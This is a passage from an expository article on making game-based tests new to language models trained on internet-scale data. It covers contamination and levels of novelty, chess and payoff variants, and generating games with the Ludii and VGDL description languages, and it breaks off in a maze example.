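# Ensuring that test games are new to models trained on internet-scale data

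## What it means for a game to be new to a model

Researchers often test large language models by having them play games. But these models learn from a large share of the public internet, which includes the rules of most published games and a great deal of advice on how to win them. A model that plays chess well may be working out its moves or repeating what it has read, and its score would look the same either way. Evaluators have therefore built games that the training data should not cover. They alter the rules of old games, generate games with programs, ask people or other models to write them, and keep some of them secret. Whether any of these methods works depends on what "new" means, and it can mean several things.

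### What is in the training text

Developers train a language model on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network predicts each token from the text before it. The training program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the network's weights slightly to improve similar predictions. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, facts, and a fair amount of nearly verbatim text, especially text that appears on many pages.

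Most of that text comes from web crawls. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes training sets of several trillion tokens drawn entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The makers of these training sets don't summarize what they contain. In a 200-billion-token sample, the paper counts about 18,500 sites with more than a thousand pages each and 14.7 million smaller ones. One would expect to find the rules of a half-forgotten board game on one of the smaller sites. The main training stage of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its data, used 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 23.7 terabytes, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

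Chess is the extreme case. A game record reads "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", and predicting the next token in it amounts to predicting the next move, so a model can learn openings as it learns any often-repeated text. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, lists opening theory, annotated games, tactical positions and instructional texts as abundant in public corpora. Developers sometimes add more on purpose. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI's training data for GPT-4 included chess games in this notation, but only those by players rated 1800 or higher. For some smaller games, the literature contains a full solution. Victor Allis solved Connect Four in 1988, showing that the first player can force a win.

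A model may be unable to use an answer that appears in its training text. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play Connect Four against a moderately strong search program. Each model lost all ten of its games, after making between 6 and 14 moves on average. So a model can score badly even on a famous game, though a good score on one is hard to interpret.

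### Why evaluators use games anyway

A program can check every move against the rules and determine the result from the final position, so nobody has to judge whether an answer was good. The evaluator can also choose how strong the opponent is. Rada and Lisý used a player that moves at random, the search program (which sometimes errs) and an exhaustive solver (which never errs). In games too large to solve, a self-play agent, which is a program trained by playing against copies of itself, can take the solver's place. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses one such agent, Leela Chess Zero, as its upper reference point.

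Equilibrium and regret are two game-theoretic standards for judging play. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In tic-tac-toe, equilibrium play by both sides ends in a draw. Regret is how much worse a move is than the best move available in the same situation. The chess version is centipawn loss, which is how much a move lowers an engine's evaluation, in hundredths of a pawn. Pleiss and colleagues cap it at 1,000 and assign that value to an illegal move, the same as for being checkmated.

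The largest public project of this kind is Kaggle Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle opened in August 2025 with chess. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gave as one motive that, with models trained on internet data, it is hard to tell solving from remembering. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced the addition of poker and the social deduction game Werewolf, and made the case that the difficulty of a game rises with the level of the competition. By November 2026 the project's ranking rested on 147,015 matches among 39 models in ten games, as Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, report. They give each model $i$ a strength $\gamma_i$ such that

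$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

and convert it to the Elo scale familiar from chess. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 424 points, 63 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, which works out at an expected score of about 59% between the two.

Such a number describes a model together with its harness, the software that passes it observations, keeps its notes and sends its moves to the game. The harness can make a large difference. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a video-game benchmark, 40% of runs without a harness did no better than random play, excluding text-only models. The harness raised scores far above that level.

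Game Arena addresses part of the memory problem, because play against a live opponent has no fixed answer key to memorize and a chess game usually departs from any recorded game within a few moves. But its ten games are all known, and Plomecka and colleagues list two of them, checkers and four in a row, as solved. The ratings are also relative, so a 63-point lead shows which model tends to win, but the lead could come from having trained on more chess books.

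### Contamination, recall, transfer and adaptation

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains the test material, or something close enough to give away the answers. The simplest case is a verbatim copy. In soft contamination, the training data contains material with the same content as a test item but different wording or form. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, define duplicates by function, so a training example duplicates a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test item.

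Contamination is a property of the training data. How the model plays is a separate matter, described here with three terms. Recall is playing from a stored solution or from strategy learned for a particular known game. Transfer is applying general strategic knowledge, learned on other games, to a game not seen before. For example, making two threats at once works in dozens of games because the opponent can only block one. Adaptation is working out or revising how to play from the rules and feedback of the current game.

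Much of the literature uses only two terms for memorization, transfer and adaptation. Pleiss and colleagues, for example, call good play in familiar territory memorization and good play outside it generalization, which can be transfer, adaptation or a mixture. The distinction among the three matters for what a new game can prove. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) state in *GENSTRAT* that a new game rules out a memorized solution but not transfer, which is what they want to measure. Others would consider the test flawed if the model had practiced heavily on similar games.

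### Four levels of novelty

A game can be new on the surface, in its names and look. *Boardwalk* (2025), which tests whether models can program board games from written rules, renamed tic-tac-toe "Peridot" and called its pieces A and V because the models probably already knew the famous games.

A game can be new in position, meaning that its rules are familiar but the particular state or level has not come up before. Pleiss and colleagues varied this kind of novelty using three sets of 500 chess positions. The first set contains positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The second contains positions reached by twenty random half-moves, none of which appear in that database. For the third, they placed pieces on the board at random. Play got worse from each set to the next. On the third set, models without extended reasoning did no better than a program choosing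 legal moves at random, and illegal moves became much more frequent although the rules had not changed. Some of the decline may be due to difficulty rather than novelty, since randomly placed pieces are unusual in other ways too.

Rule novelty means that a game's mechanics differ from those of known games. A variant, which is a known game with one or more rules, pieces or payoffs changed, has this kind of novelty. Strategy novelty means that the best way to play differs. New rules often change the best strategy, but not always. For example, if chess had an added rule that a player who gets a seventh queen wins immediately, the best strategy would be practically unchanged.

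Now take a small game. Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, each number can go only once, and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins. It looks like an exercise in arithmetic. Exactly eight triples of different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 15:

4-5-6, 3-5-7, 2-5-8 and 1-5-9, which use the 5, and 3-4-8, 2-6-7, 2-4-9 and 1-6-8, which do not.

Write the nine numbers in a 3×3 magic square:

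```
8 1 6
3 5 7
4 9 2
```

The three rows, three columns and two diagonals are those same eight triples. The game is therefore tic-tac-toe, since picking a number is the same as marking a square, and holding three numbers that sum to 15 is the same as completing a line.

Everything known about tic-tac-toe carries over to the number game. The centre is 5, the corners are the even numbers and the edges are the other odd numbers. Answering the centre with an edge loses in tic-tac-toe, and it also loses here. Suppose the first player takes 5 and the second takes 1. The first player takes 8, threatening 2, and the second has to take 2. Then the first player takes 4, which threatens both 3 (with 8) and 6 (with 5), and the second can block only one of them. Of the four levels, only the surface is new. The rules are those of tic-tac-toe with different labels, every position is a tic-tac-toe position,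 and the strategy is the same. A page of tic-tac-toe advice in the training data would therefore be soft contamination for this test, even though it shares almost no words with the rules.

Rada and Lisý had nine models each play 100 rounds of this game against the perfect solver. They measured the share of moves that were optimal, excluding positions where every move was optimal. All nine models did at least as well as on ordinary tic-tac-toe. GPT-5.4 scored 100%, compared with 98.1% on the ordinary game. Tic-tac-toe appeared by name in 58% to almost 100% of the summaries of the models' reasoning, depending on the model, so the disguise usually failed to hide the game.

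Rada and Lisý also tried two heavier disguises. The first added 5 to every number, so that players pick from 6 to 14 and need a total of 30, which leaves the underlying game unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its summaries of this version but still chose an optimal move 99% of the time. Rada and Lisý take this as evidence that the model reasoned during play. It is some evidence, but a model can recognize a game without naming it, which is why they treat the naming rates as lower bounds. The second disguise retold the original game as a story about crossing a river in three jumps, and the same model's rate of optimal moves fell to 70%. The rules and strategy were the same, so a drop in score after a game is redescribed may come from the difficulty of decoding the description and does not by itself show that the model had memorized an answer.

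A smaller-looking edit does far more. Keep the numbers 1 to 9 and make the target 16. There are again eight winning triples:

1-6-9, 1-7-8, 2-5-9, 2-6-8, 3-4-9, 3-5-8, 3-6-7, 4-5-7

In the game to 15, the number 5 belongs to four triples, just as the centre of a tic-tac-toe board belongs to four lines. In the game to 16, no number belongs to more than three triples, so no arrangement of the numbers on a 3×3 board will produce a centre, and a player who has learned "take the middle" can't apply it. The advice about double threats still holds, which is transfer, but the player must work through the new list of triples to find which numbers make double threats, which is adaptation. Changing one digit in the rules makes the rules and strategy new but leaves the surface almost the same, the reverse of what the magic square did.

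### New to which model, and when

The number game looks new only in comparison with tic-tac-toe, because people have written about it too. The University of Kentucky's *Game of Fifteen*, a set of teaching notes on the open web, contains the whole proof. Rada and Lisý justify their disguises as unlikely to appear in training data, but they also attribute the good scores on the 15 version to the fame of the magic square.

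Whether a game is new depends on the model and the date. A game invented this month is new to every model whose training ended last month, but it may not be new to any model released two years from now. Once a test is published, later crawls can collect the paper, the code and the match records. Game Arena releases its game environments and harnesses openly, which helps others check its results but also means that later models may train on those environments and harnesses.

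One remedy is a generator, a program that creates games by sampling rules, usually from a seed number so that the same game can be rebuilt. An evaluator can generate a game after the model has been trained. Shadarevian and colleagues argue that such a game is very likely to be new to the model.

When a training set is closed, an outsider can say at most that a game is very likely new to the model. A model that recites a rulebook has had it in its training data, but a model that can't name a game may also have trained on it, and nobody outside the laboratory can search the text to check. Even with an open training set, it is hard to rule a game out. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a new method for removing test data from part of the model's training mix, yet Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test, word for word, in one of the model's later training sets. The developers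 have since fixed the error. Rewordings are harder to find than exact copies, because standard filters look for shared strings of text and miss most of them. For example, a search for "three numbers that sum to 15" would not find a guide to tic-tac-toe, even though picking numbers from 1 to 9 to reach that sum is an equivalent game.

If an outside evaluator downloads a model's weights before generating a game, the model cannot have been trained on that game. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to trust that the version has not changed. In either case, the dates can only rule out training on the game as written. The training data may still have included an older game with the same structure, and finding out requires the kind of analysis that showed the race to 15 to be equivalent to tic-tac-toe.

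## Chess with altered rules and dilemmas with changed payoffs

The easiest way to make a new game is to change one rule or payoff in an old one. If a model does well on the original and badly on the variant, this suggests that it was relying on memory. But the variant may be harder, or the model may have misread the change, and an evaluator has to rule out both before attributing the drop in performance to memory.

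### What each kind of change tests

Chess has many features that a designer can change. *Go-Go-Go* (2026), a paper on a version of Go without turns, lists half a dozen pieces that each move differently, a complicated starting position, and special rules such as castling and pawn promotion.

The mildest change is to the starting position. In Chess960 the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, the same for both players, with the bishops on squares of opposite colours and the king somewhere between the rooks. There are 16 ways to place the bishops, then 6 squares for the queen and 10 pairs of squares for the knights, and the last three squares must hold rook, king, rook in that order. That makes 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 positions, one of which is the ordinary starting position. Memorized openings are of little use in the others, but the pieces move as usual and familiar tactics such as the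 knight fork still work. So Chess960 mainly tests whether a player depends on opening theory. It also isn't secret, since people play it in tournaments and publish the games.

Changing how a piece moves alters the game more, because it changes which moves are legal throughout the game and how much each piece is worth. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) gives each of eight piece types a movement rule that the model has to infer. Some of the rules come from familiar pieces. Another, moving exactly two squares diagonally, is close to how the elephant moved in shatranj, the medieval ancestor of chess, although it looks new.

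A new winning condition can reverse a move's value without changing whether it is legal. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* takes an example from Martin Gardner, the magazine's longtime writer on mathematical games: tic-tac-toe in which the first player to make three in a row loses. The first player can guarantee at least a draw by taking the centre and then always playing directly opposite the other player's last move. But the centre is also a good first move in the ordinary game, so a model may take it out of habit without reasoning about the new rule. The same habit becomes harmful when the opponent has two in a row, because blocking fills a square that the opponent would lose by taking. A variant therefore distinguishes memory from fresh reasoning only in positions where the two games call for different moves.

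Some variants change chess more fundamentally. In Kriegspiel neither player sees the other's pieces, and in KungFu-chess there are no turns. With enough changes, the result is a new game, and comparing it with ordinary chess is no longer very informative. An example is the game with infantry, cavalry and generals on a 5×5 board in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026).

### The swapped board

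The best-known chess test of this kind dates from 2023. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues) tested language models on 11 tasks, each in a standard and an altered version, such as addition in base 10 and in base 9. The altered chess task swapped the knights and bishops in the starting position, which gives one of the Chess960 arrangements. The models only had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal.

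The common first move Nf3 is legal in ordinary chess because the knight on g1 can reach f3. On the swapped board, the nearest knight starts on f1 and can reach g3 but not f3, so Nf3 is illegal and Ng3 is legal. Wu and colleagues generated 400 openings, half legal only on the ordinary board and half legal only on the swapped one, so guessing would score 50%.

With a prompt to think step by step, GPT-4 judged 87.8% of the openings correctly on the ordinary board and 53.6% on the swapped one. The other three models, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, scored between 48.5% and 60.2% on the ordinary board, so their scores had little room to fall before reaching the 50% expected from guessing. In another task, based on the card game SET, GPT-4 had to find the card that completes a valid set. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 61% when Wu and colleagues inverted the rule for one of the four attributes.

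GPT-4's skill at ordinary chess did not carry over to the altered board, where it scored near 50%. That score looks more like guessing, or a mixture of old rules and new ones, than the reciting that the paper's title suggests. Every opening in the set has opposite answers on the two boards, so if GPT-4 had ignored the swap and judged by ordinary chess as well as it usually did, it would have scored about 12%.

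More recent chess tests have mostly kept the standard rules. *Game Arena* (2026) describes a tournament in which models play standard chess without a list of legal moves, with a "Chess Opening" mode meant to make them rely less on a few openings. Pleiss and colleagues, who varied only the position, found that Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves in 0.2% of familiar positions and 51.6% of randomly arranged ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 2.2% and 72.0%, though some of its errors were answers in the wrong format. Both models ran at their lowest reasoning settings. When Pleiss and colleagues raised GPT-5 from minimal to moderate reasoning effort, its average centipawn loss fell by 72%. These results don't show how well a current model would handle swapped knights and bishops with more reasoning effort, and GPT-4's score from 2023 is a poor guide.

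### Subtracting the difficulty

Suppose that a model scores 80 out of 100 against some opponent at a known game, and 50 against the same opponent at a variant. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) It has lost 30 points, but perhaps anyone would have lost some. To find out, the evaluator has a second player play the same two matches, one with no memory of either game. A simple search program will do, if it takes the rules as input, looks a fixed number of moves ahead, and has no other knowledge. Say it scores 70 at the original and 60 at the variant. It can't have lost those 10 points by forgetting its openings, because it never knew any, so the evaluator puts them down to difficulty and subtracts them from the model's loss:

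$$(80 - 50) - (70 - 60) = 20$$

That leaves 20 points to explain. Lost recall is one explanation, and misreading the new rule is another.

The subtraction requires many games because it combines the random error in four scores. If every game ends in a win or a loss and each score comes from 100 games, the standard error of the 20-point difference is about 9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 38. With 400 games per score, the interval is half as wide.

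The reference player must also have no built-in knowledge of ordinary chess. Many chess programs contain piece values tuned for ordinary chess, or a neural network trained on it. If the variant makes that knowledge wrong, the program loses points for the same reason as the model, and the evaluator subtracts too much from the model's drop in score. A program that scores only wins and losses at the end of its search avoids this problem, but it will play badly unless the game is small.

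Wu and colleagues had no reference player, but they hardly needed one for their chess task. A program that checks each move against the rules would score 100% on both boards, so by that standard difficulty accounts for none of GPT-4's 34-point loss. They warn that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist, and this is a real problem when measuring playing strength. Between familiar and random positions, the average loss per move rose from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns for Leela Chess Zero, the reference player of Pleiss and colleagues, and from 11.7 to 298.8 for GPT-5 at moderate reasoning effort. GPT-5's rise exceeds Leela's by about 237 centipawns, which is a large gap, but the contrast is much smaller in ratios, since Leela's loss grew about 14-fold and GPT-5's about 25-fold. An evaluator should therefore pick the scale before seeing the results. Leela also trained on ordinary chess, so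 it does not provide a memory-free baseline.

A search program also can't correct for differences in reading difficulty, because it gets the rules as code, while the language model may have to read a longer or more awkward description of the variant. One remedy is to pad the description of the easier game. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) tested this on the task of finding equilibria in tables of payoffs. Success on 3×3 tables stayed at 83% when the prompts were padded to the length of a 12×12 game, but it was 7% on real 12×12 tables, so prompt length was not the main problem.

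### Checking that the model read the rule

Some of the remaining points may come from a model failing to process the change. Wu and colleagues therefore asked separately where the knights and bishops start, and GPT-4 answered correctly all 120 times, so it had evidently processed the instruction. But stating that a knight starts on f1 is much easier than tracking it through four moves, so the check doesn't show that GPT-4 could apply the instruction.

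For a stricter check, the evaluator could ask the model whether individual moves are legal in positions from the variant, then sort the errors. If the model accepts a move that is legal in ordinary chess but illegal in the variant, it is probably using the old rule. If it accepts a move that is illegal in both, it has more likely lost track of the board. Models often lose track of unfamiliar positions even under the ordinary rules, so the evaluator also needs to test equally unfamiliar positions from ordinary chess for comparison.

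### Four dilemmas from four numbers

Chess has too many positions for anyone to say exactly how a rule change affects good play, but matrix games are small enough to make this possible. In a matrix game, two players choose at the same time, usually between two actions, and a table gives the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Changing the payoffs can turn it into a different game.

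In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, Lorè and Heydari (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on four such games. All four use the payoffs 10, 5, 3 and 2 but assign them to different outcomes. The table shows what a player receives in each game.

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect | Best reply |
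|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 | Always defect |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 | Do the opposite of the other player |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Do the same as the other player |
| Prisoner's delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Always cooperate |

Swapping the 10 and the 5 changes the best reply to a cooperator, and swapping the 3 and the 2 changes the best reply to a defector. Lorè and Heydari also told the models who the players were: heads of state at a summit, chief executives, industry leaders discussing environmental rules, colleagues competing for a promotion, or two friends. The story should make no difference to a player who cares only about the payoffs. They ran each of the 20 combinations of game and story 300 times per model.

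The story affected GPT-3.5 the most, and its choices depended more on the story than on the game. GPT-4 mostly cooperated in stag hunt and prisoner's delight and mostly defected in the other two, so its choices depended on the position of the 10 in the payoffs and largely not on the positions of the 3 and the 2. When the other player was a friend, GPT-4 leaned heavily towards cooperation in every game. LLaMa-2 distinguished between the four games better than GPT-4 did, but the story influenced its choices more.

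If Lorè and Heydari had used only the prisoner's dilemma and prisoner's delight, in which one action is always best, GPT-4 would have seemed to be working out its best reply. The two games in the middle of the table showed that a cruder rule would produce the same choices. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, includes an explanation in which GPT-4 calls a stag hunt a prisoner's dilemma and then cooperates anyway. This is only one example, but it is a reason not to infer how a model will play from the name it gives a game.

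Payoffs also affected models' behaviour in later studies. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), all the models became more selfish on average when the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma were harsher, and more cooperative when they were milder, as theory predicts. But models also react to changes that they should ignore. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number only changes the units, so it should have no effect. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that such rescaling substantially shifted how often five commercial models cooperated. A test with changed payoffs should therefore include a version where the payoffs are only rescaled, to show how much behaviour changes when the game stays the same.

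### Old habits in a new game

The words "cooperate" and "defect" appear throughout a large literature, so experimenters often remove them. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the players choose blue or yellow, with no mention of a prison. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the words matter by changing the prisoner's dilemma in steps. The prompts first name the game, then leave out a hint that states the equilibrium, then present the game as a neutral task, then rescale the payoffs, and finally call the two actions Circle and Square. As long as the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated nearly 100% of the time, although defecting gives a higher payoff. With Circle and Square, all four models played an erratic mixture of the two.

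So the model had cooperated because of the familiar words, but it still could not work out the right answer without them. Other models do better. According to *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), Tewolde and colleagues found in 2026 that models defect consistently in one-shot dilemmas without the loaded framing.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, went further and changed the payoffs so that the textbook behaviour is no longer the best choice. The study tested twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In one of the games, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people tend to reject offers below about a third. In the variant,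 the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject any offer under 40.

A responder following the human habit and one following the new payoffs would both reject an offer of 20 and accept one of 45. Their choices would differ only for offers between about 30 and 40. In the original design the models made the offers themselves, and seven of nine responders never received one in that range. Bin Tareaf then gave every model the same fixed series of offers. Only R1-Distill, the one model with reasoning training, set its threshold correctly. It rejected offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a remembered human threshold, which is plausible, but a single model that stops near 30 could also have miscalculated. Qwen3-8B accepted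 every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40, which fits neither the human habit nor the new payoffs. An average rejection rate would not have distinguished this behavior from either.

In a ten-round dilemma, Bin Tareaf made cooperation the better choice in every round. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of the final rounds. Defecting at the end makes sense in the ordinary repeated dilemma, because the other player can no longer retaliate, but not in this version. The model seems to have kept part of its old strategy. This doesn't establish that habit overrode a rule the model understood. Qwen3-32B also cooperated in 95% of rounds in the ordinary game, so its nine cooperative rounds don't prove that it understood the new payoffs.

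Habits of this kind complicate the paired comparison. When a model loses points by playing an old strategy in a new game, the loss shows that it recalled the strategy, but not that it would be unable to adapt if nothing reminded it of the old game. To test whether it could adapt, an evaluator can present both the original and the variant under their familiar names and again under neutral ones. The model may score lower on the original under neutral names because it has more to decode. If it still scores higher on the variant under neutral names, the familiar name was hurting its performance. If it does equally badly on the variant under both names, habit is a less likely explanation, though a model can recognize a game without its name.

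The comparison also needs a check on how much results vary when the game stays the same. Bin Tareaf found that listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. The models tested were small, and larger ones may be steadier. But if swapping two lines of the prompt can cause a drop that large, a 20-point drop between a game and its variant is weak evidence that the model was responding to the change in the game.

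### The Gardner test

An article in Scientific American proposes a more general test, named after Gardner. A system gets the rules of a game in plain English only when the game begins, and it must play well without human help. It fails if it breaks a single rule. The idea comes from general game playing, a field in which programs compete at games whose rules they receive at the start in a formal language. The article suggests beginning with games from those competitions, such as Connect Four, Hex and Pentago, and adding ones that Gardner wrote about.

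Holding back the rules makes sense for a program like AlphaZero, which needs to know a game in advance to practise against itself. It is much less effective for a language model, because the training data probably already covers Connect Four and Gardner's columns, which have been in print for decades. The rules themselves must be new to the model, so the test would need variants or invented games, with the controls described above.

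A test that requires every move to be legal also becomes harder to pass the longer it runs. A model that makes a legal move 99.9% of the time and plays 40 moves per game would get through one game without an error about 96% of the time, but through a hundred games in a row only about 2% of the time. An error rate would therefore be more informative than a pass or fail result.

A player can follow altered rules without adapting to them. A program that picks legal moves at random never breaks a rule, but it learns nothing about how to play the game, which is why the proposal also requires strong play. A player can also see how a new rule changes the best strategy and still make an illegal move. Legal play is sometimes evidence of adaptation, though. A model that has seen many games with the knight starting on g1 has to set that pattern aside to play correctly from f1. If it does, it has adapted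 to the rule, although it may not have worked out how the rule affects strategy.

Scoring legality and move quality together can mislead. When Pleiss and colleagues counted each illegal move as a lost game, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort did worse than random legal play everywhere except in familiar positions. Much of the loss came from illegal moves rather than poor legal ones, but the score alone doesn't show this. If the test harness lists the legal moves at every turn, a model can hardly break a rule, so the test measures only how well it chooses among them.

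## Games generated from the rule languages of Ludii and GVGAI

The game description languages used in general game playing, the field behind the Gardner test, were designed so that one program could play many games. They also let a program write new games. When a game is a short text with a strict grammar, a program can change part of the text, check that the result still describes a game, and try it out with computer players. An evaluator can run this search through possible texts shortly before a test and get far more games than anyone would want to devise by hand.

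### Hex as a tree of ludemes

Ludii is a system for playing and analysing board games, which researchers at Maastricht University built to model a thousand traditional games. Piette, Soemers and colleagues (2019), in *Ludii*, describe each game as a structure of ludemes, which are conceptual building blocks such as a board, a piece, a hop or a line of three. Hex is a good example. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to join a different pair of opposite sides. A bare description looks like this:

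```
(game "Hex"
  (players 2)
  (equipment {
    (board (hex Diamond 11))
    (piece "Marker" Each)
    (regions P1 {(sites Side NE) (sites Side SW)})
    (regions P2 {(sites Side NW) (sites Side SE)})
  })
  (rules
    (play (move Add (to (sites Empty))))
    (end (if (is Connected Mover) (result Mover Win)))
  )
)
```

The equipment section for Hex sets up an 11×11 board, gives each player one type of piece and assigns each player two opposite sides. The `play` line lets a player add a piece to any empty cell. Under the `end` line, a player wins by connecting their two sides. Tic-tac-toe has the same `play` line, so a program can turn Hex into tic-tac-toe just by replacing the board with `(square 3)`, removing the regions, and replacing `is Connected Mover` with `is Line 3`.

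Changing one word in a game's rules can change which player wins. In Hex as written above, the first player can force a win. If `Win` becomes `Loss`, the player who connects their sides loses, and the losing side can delay this until the last cell is filled. On a board with 121 cells, the first player fills that cell, so the second player can now force a win. The game is not new, though, because mathematicians have analysed this version and Ludii's own Hex file includes it as an option, along with board sizes from 3×3 to 19×19.

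Ludii's grammar is derived from its source code. Each ludeme corresponds to a Java class, and the inputs that the class accepts determine what can go inside the ludeme's parentheses. This arrangement, called a class grammar, lets Ludii turn any valid description directly into a running game. Descriptions are also short. Piette and colleagues count 24 tokens for tic-tac-toe and 548 for chess, against 381 and 4,392 in the older logic-based language from Stanford University. Every description fits in a QR code, according to Stephenson, Piette and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of the Ludii General Game System*. Short descriptions help a search for new games, because one edit is likely to change something that a player would notice. In the Stanford language, just enlarging the board from 3×3 to 4×4 requires changing many lines.

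*The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2022) proves that the language can express an equivalent of every finite extensive-form game, meaning any game that can be drawn as a finite tree of moves, including games with chance and hidden information. The proof turns the whole tree into a board. Markers move along its branches, and each player has a separate copy of the tree that shows only what that player knows. The game tree of tic-tac-toe has 549,946 nodes, so a board with a copy for each of the two players and a neutral copy would need about 1.65 million points. This board would replace a description of 24 tokens. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a search through short descriptions will find very unusual games, because most finite games have no short description.

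### Breeding new board games

Todd, Piette and colleagues (2024) built *GAVEL*, the main system for breeding Ludii games. They started with 1,182 game descriptions and replaced the names of games and pieces with abstract labels. They removed puzzles, mancala games and descriptions over 1,024 tokens, which left 574 games for training and 14 to breed from. They then trained CodeLlama-13b, a language model for code, on 49,968 exercises. In each exercise, an expression in parentheses was removed from a training game, and the model had to restore it from the text on either side.

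To make a new game, GAVEL deletes a random expression from an existing one and has the model fill the gap. The model never trained on the 14 starting games, so it can't restore the missing part from memory. Instead, it writes something that fits, often a mechanic it learned from a different game. GAVEL can therefore recombine games without splicing in part of a second one, because the model draws on what it learned in training.

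Todd and colleagues use an archive that keeps only the best game of each kind, because the search might otherwise fill up with near-copies of one good game. Ludii describes games by 510 properties, such as whether the two sides have different pieces. The researchers compress these properties into two numbers and divide the resulting plane into a 40-by-40 grid. A new game enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the game already there. Each run had 500 steps, with three mutations of each of three games per step, for 4,500 attempts per run.

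One of the more interesting games GAVEL produced is a variant of Yavalath, which an earlier program invented and which was later sold commercially. In Yavalath, four in a row wins but three in a row loses. GAVEL changed these numbers to five and four and added the capture rule of Go, which lets a player remove enemy pieces by surrounding them. Yavalath players often make a threat that the opponent can only block by completing a losing line. This tactic still works in the new game, but it is less reliable because the opponent may be able to capture part of the threatening line. Captures can also help the attacker. In a sample game between two search programs, Black captures White's defending pieces and creates a second threat in the same move.

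### Screening by playing

Most random edits make a game worse, so GAVEL runs the tests that need the least computation first. A description that doesn't compile gets a score of −3, and one that compiles but doesn't produce a playable game gets −2. If the game is playable, two players who move at random play it 100 times. GAVEL assigns −1 if one side's win rate exceeds the other's by more than 50 percentage points, or if players have a choice of moves in fewer than half of the positions.

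Draws and length come into the score only at the next stage, when a search program plays ten games against itself with a quarter of a second per move. After 50 moves per player GAVEL stops a game and counts it as a draw. The final score combines six measures, each between 0 and 1: balance, the share of games without a draw, the share that reach an end, the share of turns with a choice, the share of the board that gets used, and how often the search program beats a random player. GAVEL takes their harmonic mean, which punishes a single bad failure. A game with five perfect measures and one of 0.01 would have an ordinary average of 0.84, but its harmonic mean is

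$$\frac{6}{5 + 1/0.01} \approx 0.06$$

Random play is a weak test of balance. Two random players win about equally often at Hex, although a perfect first player always wins. The ten games with the search program are a better test but a noisy one, since two equally matched players will split ten games 8–2 or worse about 11% of the time. The last measure matters most for testing a model, because a game in which search does no better than chance does not reward skill. But a shallow trick may be enough to beat a random player. The ordinary games in *Ludax* (2025), a later board-game language that runs on graphics processors, have a median GAVEL score of 0.69, and the paper counts anything above 0.4 as potentially interesting. An evaluator would want a stricter test, such as whether a deeper search beats a shallower one.

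One of GAVEL's runs ended with 185 new games in its archive, of which 130 passed the minimum tests. Of the 62 games in cells that no existing Ludii game occupies, 29 passed (47%), compared with 101 of the other 123 (82%). The games least like existing ones were therefore the most likely to be broken, which is a problem for anyone who wants unfamiliar tests. Part of the gap may exist because remote cells had fewer candidates, so a broken game there was less likely to be replaced by a better one.

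### A maze game in four parts

The Video Game Description Language, or VGDL, does for simple arcade games what Ludii's language does for board games. The General Video Game AI framework, GVGAI, runs games written in it. A VGDL file has four parts, which this maze shows, adapted from an example in Jiwatode, Rosenhahn and Dockhorn (2026), *Compiling VGDL into Causal Models*:

```
SpriteSet
  hero > MovingAvatar
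  trap > Immovable
  door > Immovable
  wall > Immovable
LevelMapping
  H > hero
  T > trap
  D > door
  w > wall
InteractionSet
  hero wall > stepBack
  door hero > killSprite
  hero trap > killSprite
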